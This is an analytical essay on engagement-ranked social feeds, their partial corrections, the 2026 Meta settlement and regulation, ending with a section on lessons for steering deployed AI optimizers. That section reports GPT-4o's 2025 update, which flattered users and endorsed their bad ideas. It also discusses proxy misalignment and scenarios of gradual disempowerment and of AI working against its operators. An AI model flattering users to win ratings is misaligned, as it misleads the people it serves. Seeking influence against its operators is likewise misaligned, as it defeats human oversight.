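| Facebook's emergency measures, 2020 | Temporary protection during the election | Bagchi and colleagues: untrustworthy outlets' share of news views down about 24% | Many ended within weeks, a few kept |
| Meta's reduction of politics, 2021–2025 | Politics down from 6% to under 3% of views | Talaga and colleagues: reactions to US news down 78%. Giglietto: Italian politicians' views per post down 72% | Reversed in January 2025 |
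| X's weights, 2026 | Adjusted to stop angry replies attracting similar posts | None found | Too early to say |
| Optional controls | Little published on uptake | Kaplan and colleagues: "Not Interested" works while people keep using it | Mostly still available |

These measurements all cover what people saw or responded to, not polarization, attention or wellbeing. Even a large fall therefore doesn't show that a correction undid any harm to users.

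### Why so much remained

Most of the corrections changed one part of a system whose other parts still favoured similar posts. Removing the weight on one signal, as happened with the "angry" reaction, leaves the other weights in place. Demoting a post by a percentage may not be enough either, because a post with a very high score can lose half of it and still come first. One Facebook employee described "civic demotions not working" as a "scary thought."

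Rules about a topic also depend on software recognizing that topic. Facebook promised to stop recommending political groups around the 2020 election, but The Markup (2021) found 12 political groups among the 100 groups most often recommended to its panel of users. Facebook had classified groups by their posts over the previous seven days, so a political group could lose that classification by going quiet for a week. Neighbourhood groups caused the opposite problem when they suddenly became political during the protests after George Floyd's murder.

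Publishers and users didn't return to their old habits. American news outlets posted about as often as before even as reactions to their posts collapsed, so Meta still had the material to promote again in 2025. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) examined the pages and groups that more than 1,100 Americans followed, and found that about 18 per cent of the posts from 2012 to 2023 were political. That figure covers what the pages and groups published, not what appeared in people's feeds, where Meta said politics made up about 3 per cent of content. Users also keep the accounts they follow. YouTube's policy didn't remove subscriptions, and people in the X experiment who had followed activists through the ranked feed would still have seen those activists' posts in a chronological one.

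These reactions support the claim that a company can change its system but not choose the outcome. Meta could halve the politics in the feed, but its leaders presumably didn't intend to reduce charitable donations or to help fringe accounts in Italy overtake members of parliament. The successes support the opposite view. Setting the "angry" weight to zero took one decision and seems to have done roughly what its supporters hoped, so at least some of the harm had continued only because nobody had made that decision earlier.

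Whether a change lasted depended largely on its downsides for the company. Setting the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero had no measurable effect on activity, and Facebook kept it there. Facebook dropped limits that slowed the growth of groups, and it ended the harshest demotion of politics when the downsides became clear. But it kept comments and shares out of its political ranking for years after learning that this reduced use of the site, which counts against the view that it would never give up engagement.

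Meta abandoned the wider policy thirteen days before Trump's second inauguration. Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, said that the approach had been too blunt and that users were dissatisfied. Meta's own research supports both complaints, but it was more than two years old by then, so the change of government probably influenced the timing.

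## What have courts and legislatures changed?

On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed with American states to make changes that courts can enforce, most of which last ten years. Meta has less freedom over these changes than it had in 2025, when it brought politics back into its feeds with only an announcement. The agreement ended a federal trial in Oakland, California, in its second week, before Zuckerberg had testified. Ortutay and Chan (2026) report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that four states had accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and hiding them from the public. Meta had lost before juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico that spring, but it admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement.

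In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) counts 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories among the signatories to the Meta settlement. Texas settled separately for $1 billion, Florida is still suing, and New Mexico has won its own cases. The settlement is a consent judgment, an agreement that a court adopts as its order. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same day, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). PPC Land reports that each state receives its first payment only after a court enters that state's own judgment.

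### What Meta agreed to

By default, Meta will limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined. It will also lock them out of the apps from midnight to 6 a.m., except for messaging. Time spent messaging or watching long videos won't count towards the two hours. Only a parent can relax either limit. Meta will also hide like counts by default, mute most notifications during school hours and interrupt teenagers with a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use.

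Teenagers can also choose a non-personalized, chronological feed and turn off autoplay. A parent can make either compulsory.

According to Khaleej Times' *Meta to impose 2-hour daily limit, block teen Instagram, Facebook night use* (2026), an AFP report, Meta has four months to offer the new feed, six to introduce the night block and a year to build an accurate system for estimating users' ages. These periods end in late December 2026, late February 2027 and August 2027, so in December 2026 it is too early to have measured the whole package's effects.

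The limits will work only if Meta can tell who is a teenager. Its system may mistake no more than 3 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults, so some teenagers could keep an adult account without Meta missing its target. If Meta hasn't verified the age on a new account after 14 days, it must treat the user as a teenager.

Meta and a committee of attorneys general will jointly choose an independent auditor to check compliance. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the auditor can see raw data and internal documents. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but doesn't otherwise have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a research organization, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit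 reports confidential, so parents couldn't judge the data for themselves. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* mentions public summaries, which would meet part of his objection. AFP says the auditing lasts ten years, while EPIC, a privacy group, says five.

According to AFP, Meta will pay about $11.7 billion in ten annual instalments, and another $5 billion only if rival platforms sign comparable agreements. It also owes $75 million for the states' legal costs and $459 million for older claims about Cambridge Analytica. These sums total about $17.2 billion, in line with headlines that reported $17 billion, while the $18 billion in other headlines includes Texas. The guaranteed instalments average $1.17 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, so the payments alone give the company little reason to rethink its business.

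Reactions to the deal were mixed. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called it imperfect but said it included many protections her organization had been fighting for. EPIC called the terms an improvement but noted that most repeat what state laws already require or what Meta says its teen accounts already do. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, opposes the deal, objecting that adults as well as teenagers will have to go through age estimation and that parents who want to relax the limits will receive a lot of information about their children's online lives.

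### The feed within the two hours

None of these terms changes what the ranking system is designed to increase. A teenager with a time limit will see fewer posts, but the system will still select them by predicted engagement.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director and the first witness at the Oakland trial, made much the same criticism. In The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026), he compares the limit to allowing children two hours of cigarettes a day, which would be "still as bad for you because of what's getting delivered". He may be underrating the limit, because a night block should help whatever the feed contains if the harm comes mostly from lost sleep. Families in the British pilot gave their most consistent accounts of better sleep under a curfew. But his criticism is sound if the harm comes from the selection of posts, such as a run of dieting videos.

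The two-hour daily limit also removes Meta's incentive to lengthen sessions for teenagers who reach it, but not for those who use Instagram less. If a teenager would otherwise use the app for 70 minutes a day, Meta can still gain up to 50 minutes by keeping them on longer, and it can use the same ranking system to try.

Meta has responded by offering a non-personalized feed as an option. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), it says that it will periodically remind teenagers of this option and that parents can require it. This goes further than a setting buried in a menu, but it still relies on people changing a default, which most users seem not to do. Meta also has a commercial reason to keep the personalized feed as the default, because people in the 2020 experiments spent much less time on its platforms without it.

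No published trial has tested whether a chronological default makes teenagers happier. The states could have asked for one as part of the settlement. Meta has to identify its teenage users anyway, and an auditor is already looking at the data, so the company could give some teenagers the chronological feed by default and compare them with the rest.

### Why the terms depend on rivals

Some of the terms become stricter if Meta's competitors accept comparable ones.

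| Term | From Meta alone | If rivals adopt comparable rules |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Meta's apps | One hour per app, two hours across them |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Payments to the states | About $11.7 billion | About $16.7 billion |

The rivals are TikTok and YouTube. Mondaq's *Meta’s Historic Settlement With State Attorneys General* lists Snap as a third, but several other accounts leave it out. According to Ortutay and Chan, TikTok and YouTube would have to introduce a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and split a matching payment between them.

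Meta explains its promise to pay more if its competitors face restrictions by saying that teenagers who run into a limit on one app "simply move to another". The experiment by Goodman and colleagues suggests this is mostly right, at least for people paid to cut their use, who spent most of the time freed from Instagram on other apps. A limit on Meta's apps alone could therefore reduce teenagers' time on those apps far more than it reduced their total time on apps.

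AEI, an American think tank, adds that Meta has a commercial motive, because common rules would reduce its disadvantage as the only major platform with such limits. Both explanations lead to the same request. If Meta believes that rivals would otherwise take its teenage users, $5 billion, or about 2.5 per cent of one year's revenue, might be a reasonable price for preventing that. Meta could also make the offer without expecting to pay if it thinks rivals will refuse.

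Keller has found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. The payment also gives the states a stake in the outcome. California is due about $1.5 billion regardless, and up to $2.2 billion if the competitors join.

TikTok responded a month later with a settlement in Alabama. It will pay the state $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Some of the wording matches Meta's, but Keller considers TikTok's commitments to change its product quite weak by comparison. Alabama also signed Meta's agreement, which pays the state extra only if Meta's rivals take on equivalent obligations. The two bonuses could therefore conflict, because TikTok's depends on other states accepting its terms. If many states take the weaker deal, the stricter limits in the right-hand column may never apply.

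Competition only partly excuses inaction, because Meta was evidently able to act alone once not acting looked worse. It accepted the first set of restrictions without waiting for anyone else, while a jury was hearing evidence and after it had told the court that penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion.

### State laws on personalized feeds

California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both passed in 2024, require a platform to get a parent's consent before giving a minor a feed selected using data about that minor. This reverses the default in the Meta settlement, under which a teenager gets the personalized feed unless somebody turns it off. New York's law takes effect on 25 January 2027, according to Mondaq. California's law covers only users whom companies know to be minors until 1 January 2027, when companies must start checking ages.

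These laws restrict the data that software may use, but they do not prohibit ranking by engagement. A feed that showed every teenager the most commented-on posts in the country would still rank by engagement without using personal data. A company is more likely to offer posts from followed accounts, which would remove both the engagement ranking and the personalization.

The main legal obstacle is the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. But it left open whether the same protection covers feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the California law, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand. The judges thought that whether a feed is protected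 could depend on how it works, which an association suing for all its members couldn't establish. They blocked the part of the law that would have hidden like counts from minors by default.

The companies therefore had to sue individually. Meta argues in its November 2025 complaint (Courthouse News, 2025) that its services let billions of people share ideas on politics, health and social issues, and that the restrictions on personalized feeds violate the First Amendment.

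The question the Supreme Court left open is awkward for the companies. X says that it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its ranking and lets the model learn from what users do. The more accurate that description is, the harder it is to compare X to a newspaper editor. A company that wants an editor's protection has to show that it makes judgments about content, but doing so would make it harder to claim that its feed only reflects what users want.

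Meta's settlement avoids these questions, because a company can agree to terms that a legislature might not be allowed to impose. For example, Meta will hide like counts for teenagers in California, even though the appeals court blocked the state from requiring this. Keller regards such agreements as a workaround that gives the public, including the children concerned, no real opportunity to object. In comments to Bansal and Hendrix, Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, argues instead that by asking a court to approve the terms, Meta has conceded that the law can regulate a platform's design. Meta could reply that agreeing to these terms concedes nothing about what a state may require.

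### Australia's ban on accounts

Australia has limited exposure most directly. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, X and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty.

In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is roughly two for every person in the country aged 10 to 16, so the figure can't be the number of children who left social media. Many children had several accounts, and some were probably dormant. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, acknowledged at the time that some children under 16 still had active accounts.

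A child can get around the rule by giving a false age or borrowing a parent's account, and the law doesn't forbid watching videos without an account. On YouTube, a signed-out child still gets recommendations, though they are based on less history. Signing out may also remove protections that depend on identifying the viewer, such as parental controls.

eSafety has commissioned an evaluation, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as a partner, that will follow young people and their families for more than two years. A full answer on wellbeing is therefore unlikely before 2028, and the number of closed accounts can't stand in for one.

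The evaluators will struggle to find a comparison group, because the ban took effect across the whole country on one day. They could compare children just under 16 with those just over, but the ban also affects a 16-year-old whose younger friends have left Instagram. They could compare Australia with New Zealand, but anything else that changed in either country would affect the result.

Because the ban applies to a whole age group, it could reveal any collective benefits that the existing trials on individuals would miss. Widespread evasion would weaken that test, because children who followed the rule would again be missing out. Even a clear improvement would be weak evidence about the effects of engagement ranking, since the ban cuts off friends, like counts and the ranked feed all at once.

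### European rules on ranking

The European Union regulates ranking more directly. Its Digital Services Act requires every platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. A company could comply by offering a list of the most popular posts, as it could under the American state laws.

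Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram made the chronological feed hard to find and returned people to the feed based on profiling when they closed the app or moved to another part of it. On 2 October 2025, less than four weeks before a Dutch general election, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that this broke the EU's Digital Services Act. It gave Meta two weeks to make the chronological feed easy to reach and to keep it on until the user switched, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

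The court held that a choice isn't real if the software keeps undoing it. It did not find that the profiled feed was harmful or tell Meta how to rank posts. Its order covered Dutch users of any age, whereas the American settlement gives a lasting choice only to teenagers.

Other parts of the Act address the ranking objective itself. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services pose, including those to public health, elections and the wellbeing of minors, if necessary by adapting their recommender systems. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against these companies, published guidelines on protecting minors that advise platforms to give more weight to what young users say they want to see than to what their behaviour suggests. This advice is the closest that any measure in force on either side of the Atlantic comes to an instruction to replace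 the proxy, but it is not binding. Ranking by stated preference could also create more of an echo chamber, as it did in the feeds that Milli and colleagues simulated.

The Commission has twice used its powers against addictive design on TikTok, at very different speeds. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that had just launched in France and Spain and gave people points for watching videos. TikTok withdrew the rewards programme from the EU, and by early August its promise not to bring it back was legally binding.

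The case against TikTok's main app began two months earlier, in February 2024. The Commission took two years to reach a preliminary finding that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalized recommender system together broke the Act. It said TikTok should change the basic design of the service, including the recommender system. TikTok rejected the finding. A final decision against the company could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

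The two cases differ in legal complexity as well as size, but Winner's account would predict the contrast. The rewards programme was only weeks old, so TikTok could drop it with little disruption. By 2024 the main feed was the product, and millions of users, creators and advertisers had organized their habits or income around it.

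## What does the case show about steering deployed optimizers?

A ranking system is a deployed optimizer, meaning a system in live use that keeps adjusting its outputs to raise a chosen measure. People who worry about more powerful AI often cite engagement-ranked feeds, because companies have used them to optimize a proxy across billions of people for well over a decade. Those who cite the feeds draw very different lessons from them.

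### Optimizing a target that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when optimizing only part of what someone values is harmful. In their model, a person cares about several qualities of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one quality means less of another. The person gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of the qualities, and the machine maximizes it.

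One of their examples is a feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The total benefit is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are finite, the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The designer puts only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy, because they are easier to measure. The table follows this example from an invented starting point.

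| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | Proxy | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Some optimization | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimization | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Total benefit rises at first because the chronological feed provides little revenue or engagement quality. Lowering diversity from 7 to 6.9 lets revenue rise from 1 to about 1.5, a good trade. In the fourth row, lowering diversity from 1 to 0.9 raises revenue by only about 0.01. The machine makes that trade anyway because its proxy doesn't include diversity. The last 1 per cent of growth in the proxy lowers total benefit by nearly 2 points and leaves the designer worse off than with the chronological feed.

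The early rise depends on where the example starts. A feed that began with 5 of everything would get worse from the first step. The theorem guarantees only the eventual loss. For any level of benefit, however low, a machine that fully optimizes a fixed, incomplete proxy will end up below that level if at least one omitted quality can fall far enough. The proof also assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This is true, for example, if each further gain in a quality is worth less than the last compared with what it uses up.

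A small error in the proxy can be enough to misdirect an optimizer. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that reward a means as if it were an end. Suppose a goal is worth 100 points but takes 50 steps to reach each time, so pursuing it earns 2 points a step. If the proxy also gives 5 points for every step spent at an intermediate stage, the optimizer earns more by staying there forever. (The ratio of 5 to 100 comes from the paper, but the numbers are otherwise invented.) Comments are a means to friendship in roughly this sense, and Facebook's 2018 formula rewarded them directly.

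Real feeds don't seem to have gone as far as the theorem allows, since their measured average effects on mood and polarization are small. One reason may be that a feed loses engagement when it makes people miserable enough to quit, so engagement does reflect wellbeing a little. But this limit is unreliable. Krueger and colleagues note that a recommender can improve its metrics by driving away the users it predicts badly. And if the feed has changed users' preferences, those who remain may not want to leave.

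The model also includes only one person's values, so it leaves out conflicts between people. Facebook's executives and its users may have wanted different things. Zuckerberg reportedly declined to give up engagement to reduce viral reshares, so the ranking system may have been doing what the company wanted. In that case, a more complete proxy for the company's wishes wouldn't have helped the users.

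### Why updating the target helps

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, the person picks the few qualities where a small improvement would matter most, and the machine optimizes those until the next revision. In the table, these are revenue and engagement quality until the third row, and diversity and wellbeing for a feed that has already reached the fourth.

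Revising the proxy reliably improves matters only under certain conditions. The machine must not destroy one quality without gaining in another. Otherwise, even a short run could do harm, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. People must also revise the proxy often enough to keep up with the machine, know which qualities have become scarce, and still be able to change what the machine pursues.

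Companies can easily change what their feeds optimize for, but they have lacked the knowledge to steer them well. Their revisions mostly replaced one measure of user behaviour with another. Community wellbeing, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider extremely hard to measure, was mostly left out of the formula.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He recommended technologies that are easy to correct, so that mistakes matter less.

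Feeds fit the dilemma imperfectly. The optimizer stayed easy to change, as when Facebook adjusted the weight its ranking gave "angry" reactions, but the habits and income that depended on it became hard to change. Some of the early ignorance was also avoidable, because academics had given warnings.

OpenAI corrected a comparable mistake in days. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. It explained that it had trained the model to maximize users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings along with its existing goals, and that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that limited flattery. Before the release, users in A/B tests had seemed to like the update, and OpenAI went ahead even though some expert testers had felt that the model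 was slightly off.

The correction was quick partly because anyone could notice the flattery in a single conversation and post a screenshot. OpenAI also had the previous version ready to restore, and hardly anyone could have come to depend on a three-day-old update. A feed that slightly worsens a teenager's mood over a year is much harder to catch. Users did become attached to GPT-4o itself. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 that August, so many protested that the company restored the older model for paying customers within days.

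We can't yet tell whether chatbots will repeat the history of feeds, because companies publish little about whether they reward models for longer conversations or return visits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that the popularity of AI companions and some of the harm from flattering models surprised most observers. A thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference than to a click, but it is still a proxy, so asking people what they like doesn't remove the problem of optimizing for one.

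### Slow loss of control or ordinary adaptation

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning will increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", and that this could cause a slow-rolling catastrophe. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a sceptical reply, summarizes his argument that easily measured goals are generally easier to optimize than others, and that the difference is much larger for machine learning than for people and institutions. Society could therefore keep optimizing measurable goals well after they stop matching what it wants.

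Feeds are good evidence for this mechanism, and YouTube's pursuit of clicks and then of watch time is close to a textbook example. But feeds don't support the later stage of Christiano's story. In the discussion below his post, he explained that once things have gone badly wrong, recognizing the problem would require people to engage with facts beyond human comprehension. People could understand the faults of feeds. BuzzFeed's chief executive described one of them within a year of the 2018 ranking change, and Facebook's own researchers wrote memos about it.

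Carl Shulman, another researcher in that discussion, doubted that a half-corrected world could last. He thought that people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to "largely reverse things like Facebook click-maximization manipulation", and that people who had lost the power to reverse such things would lose nearly all control over the future. Feeds have so far stayed between these two outcomes. Researchers have used a language model to move hostile posts down people's feeds, which is the sort of tool Shulman had in mind, but the tool's existence doesn't give companies a reason to use it.

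*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states mostly serve people because they need people. Voters and consumers steer these systems deliberately, but firms also need workers, governments need taxpayers, and ideas need human minds to spread. If AI takes over these roles, even without rebelling, there will be less pressure on these systems to serve people. Firms that keep humans in charge will lose to firms that don't, and the winners can spend their wealth on shaping laws and opinion.

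They use feeds as an early example. They write that A/B testing and recommendation algorithms have already made content more addictive, that human creators cater to the algorithms' quirks, and that society has been slow to develop cultural "antibodies" to the dangers. CeSIA's *Systemic Risks*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, adds that recommenders influence culture and politics, which in turn influence the rules governments pass about AI.

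The case supports a narrower claim in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that where a market already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively. It doesn't test the paper's central claim, which concerns systems that no longer need people. A feed depends on people to watch, post and buy what is advertised, which is why Facebook's staff were so worried when users stopped posting. The evidence on social antibodies is mixed, because parents' pledges, lawsuits and age limits took almost twenty years to develop but did arrive despite the companies' wealth.

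*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Technical progress in feed ranking seems to have continued through every scandal, so the case offers little support for this criticism.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view from Kulveit and colleagues. They expect AI to transform society over decades, and people and organizations to keep most of the control. Their guide cites social media as a technology whose effects emerge from its interaction with people and can't be predicted from the technology alone. They therefore advise governments to invest in resilience, the ability to adapt to harms that nobody foresaw. They also see many points at which people can intervene, because a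 system does harm only once somebody deploys it.

Recent events are roughly what advocates of resilience would expect. Courts applied old ideas such as negligence and public nuisance to a new product, and Meta changed it. But Facebook began ranking by algorithm in 2009 and did not accept court-enforced limits for American teenagers until 2026, and even those limits allowed it to keep ranking for engagement. The 17-year delay is a problem for the resilience approach, because a society can rely on institutions this slow only if the harm can wait that long. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which also favours resilience, acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

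*AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual effects don't show that AI resembles earlier technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. If so, even a quick and successful correction of feeds would have been weak evidence about later systems.

### What feeds cannot do

Most ranking systems don't plan ahead. They don't resist when engineers change their weights, though managers, trade associations and users may. Ranking systems also can't send emails, move money or copy themselves to another company's servers. All their effects begin with a person looking at a screen, and that person can put the phone down, even if they are reluctant to.

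An AI agent that plans ahead and uses software tools might have none of these limitations, so feeds are very poor evidence about catastrophes in which a machine works against its operators. One example is the scenario in the second half of Christiano's post, where training produces systems that try to expand their own influence.

The history of feeds is evidence that AI will cause a slow catastrophe only to the extent that this history is more likely if the pessimists are right than if they are wrong. Both sides can explain its modest average harm and late, partial correction, so it should not change anyone's estimate much. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity will gradually and permanently lose control to AI, and that this history had a 60 per cent chance of happening if the pessimists are right and a 50 per cent chance if they are wrong. (All three numbers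 are invented.) They should then raise their estimate to just under 12 per cent.

The case is much better evidence about chronic harm from which societies can recover than about catastrophe. It suggests that companies will deploy a proxy before they measure what it omits, and that competition will discourage them from correcting it, but not that they will lose the ability to correct it. A chronic harm could become a catastrophe if people lost the ability to correct the proxy, which they still have with feeds.

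### Ranking for something else

The most direct remedy is to optimize something other than engagement. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) compared five rankings in an experiment published in full as *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026). They first asked 500 Americans to upvote, downvote or pass on 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

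Another 1,000 people rated their belief about each topic from 0 to 100, read three posts about it, and rated their belief again. The ranking determined which three of the 12 available posts they saw.

| Ranking | Posts shown |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
| Engagement | Most votes, counting upvotes and downvotes |
| Personalized engagement | Most upvotes from the reader's political side |
| Bridging-based | Most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes |
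| Intelligence-based | Most upvotes from the other side plus passes from the reader's own side |

The intelligence-based ranking was meant to find facts that the reader's own side tends to overlook. To score the forecasts, the researchers compared the group's average belief with the outcome, which counted as 100 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

collective error = (outcome − average belief)²

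July did set a record, so if a group's average belief in the record rose from 60 to 70 out of 100, its squared error would fall from 1,600 to 900. The members could still disagree, so a ranking could improve accuracy without producing consensus.

The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports that personalized engagement ranking left people with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any of the other four rankings. Yet participants liked what it showed them and rated these feeds as more insightful. The bridging-based ranking increased consensus and the intelligence-based ranking improved accuracy, but only on some topics.

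Three posts in one sitting is very little exposure to social media, and the accuracy results rest on only three forecasts. The word "engagement" is also slightly misleading. The instructions defined an upvote as agreeing with a post or thinking that more people should see it, so the most harmful ranking promoted posts that the reader's own side approved of. Such approval is closer to a stated preference than to a click. The plain engagement ranking, which also counted downvotes, did less harm. Like the Twitter audit, the experiment therefore gives reason to worry about ranking by approval as well as by engagement.

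Bridging can also have unwanted effects. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues applied it to 70 million links shared on Facebook. A simple version could improve the quality of the top-ranked websites, but it could also push down links about controversial topics. An abortion campaigner might lose readers under such a ranking even if she argued carefully.

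The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found that alternative rankings can also work in live feeds, though the effects were small. Lorenz-Spreen concedes in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) that a better algorithm has little value if users just leave the platform. Each alternative ranking is also an incomplete proxy, so a company that adopts one still has to find out what it omits.

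### Comparison groups, outside data and common rules

A company could test whether its ranking affects users' mood over the long term by keeping a random group of users on a different ranking for years and surveying both groups. It would need answers from about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in mood of 0.05 standard deviations. A large platform has enough users for this. If a service with a billion users set aside 1 per cent of them, fewer than one in a thousand of that group would need to reply. Like other experiments on individuals, the comparison would miss effects that reach everybody, whichever ranking they see.

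A company can also withhold an unwelcome result, so outsiders need access to the data. They have repeatedly found things that the companies' accounts left out, such as the rebound in YouTube's conspiracy recommendations. X's published code shows the weights, but not how changing them affected people. Access to a company's long-running experiments, with a dated log of ranking changes, would probably be more useful than the code.

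Competition makes all of this harder for one company to do alone. According to the University of Copenhagen, Burton and his colleagues think regulation may be necessary because platforms may hesitate to adopt rankings that threaten their business. The stricter limits in Meta's settlement depend on its rivals accepting comparable ones.

But common rules can conflict with the need to keep updating the target. If a court fixed today's best formula for every platform for ten years, it would impose the kind of fixed, incomplete proxy whose risks the theorem describes, and no company could discover a better formula by trying one. A safer rule would fix the procedure instead, requiring every large platform to maintain comparison groups, give outsiders the results, and revise its ranking when an agreed outcome gets worse. This rule would be harder to enforce than a two-hour limit, because a regulator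 can check a teenager's time on an app more easily than whether a company seriously tried to improve its ranking.
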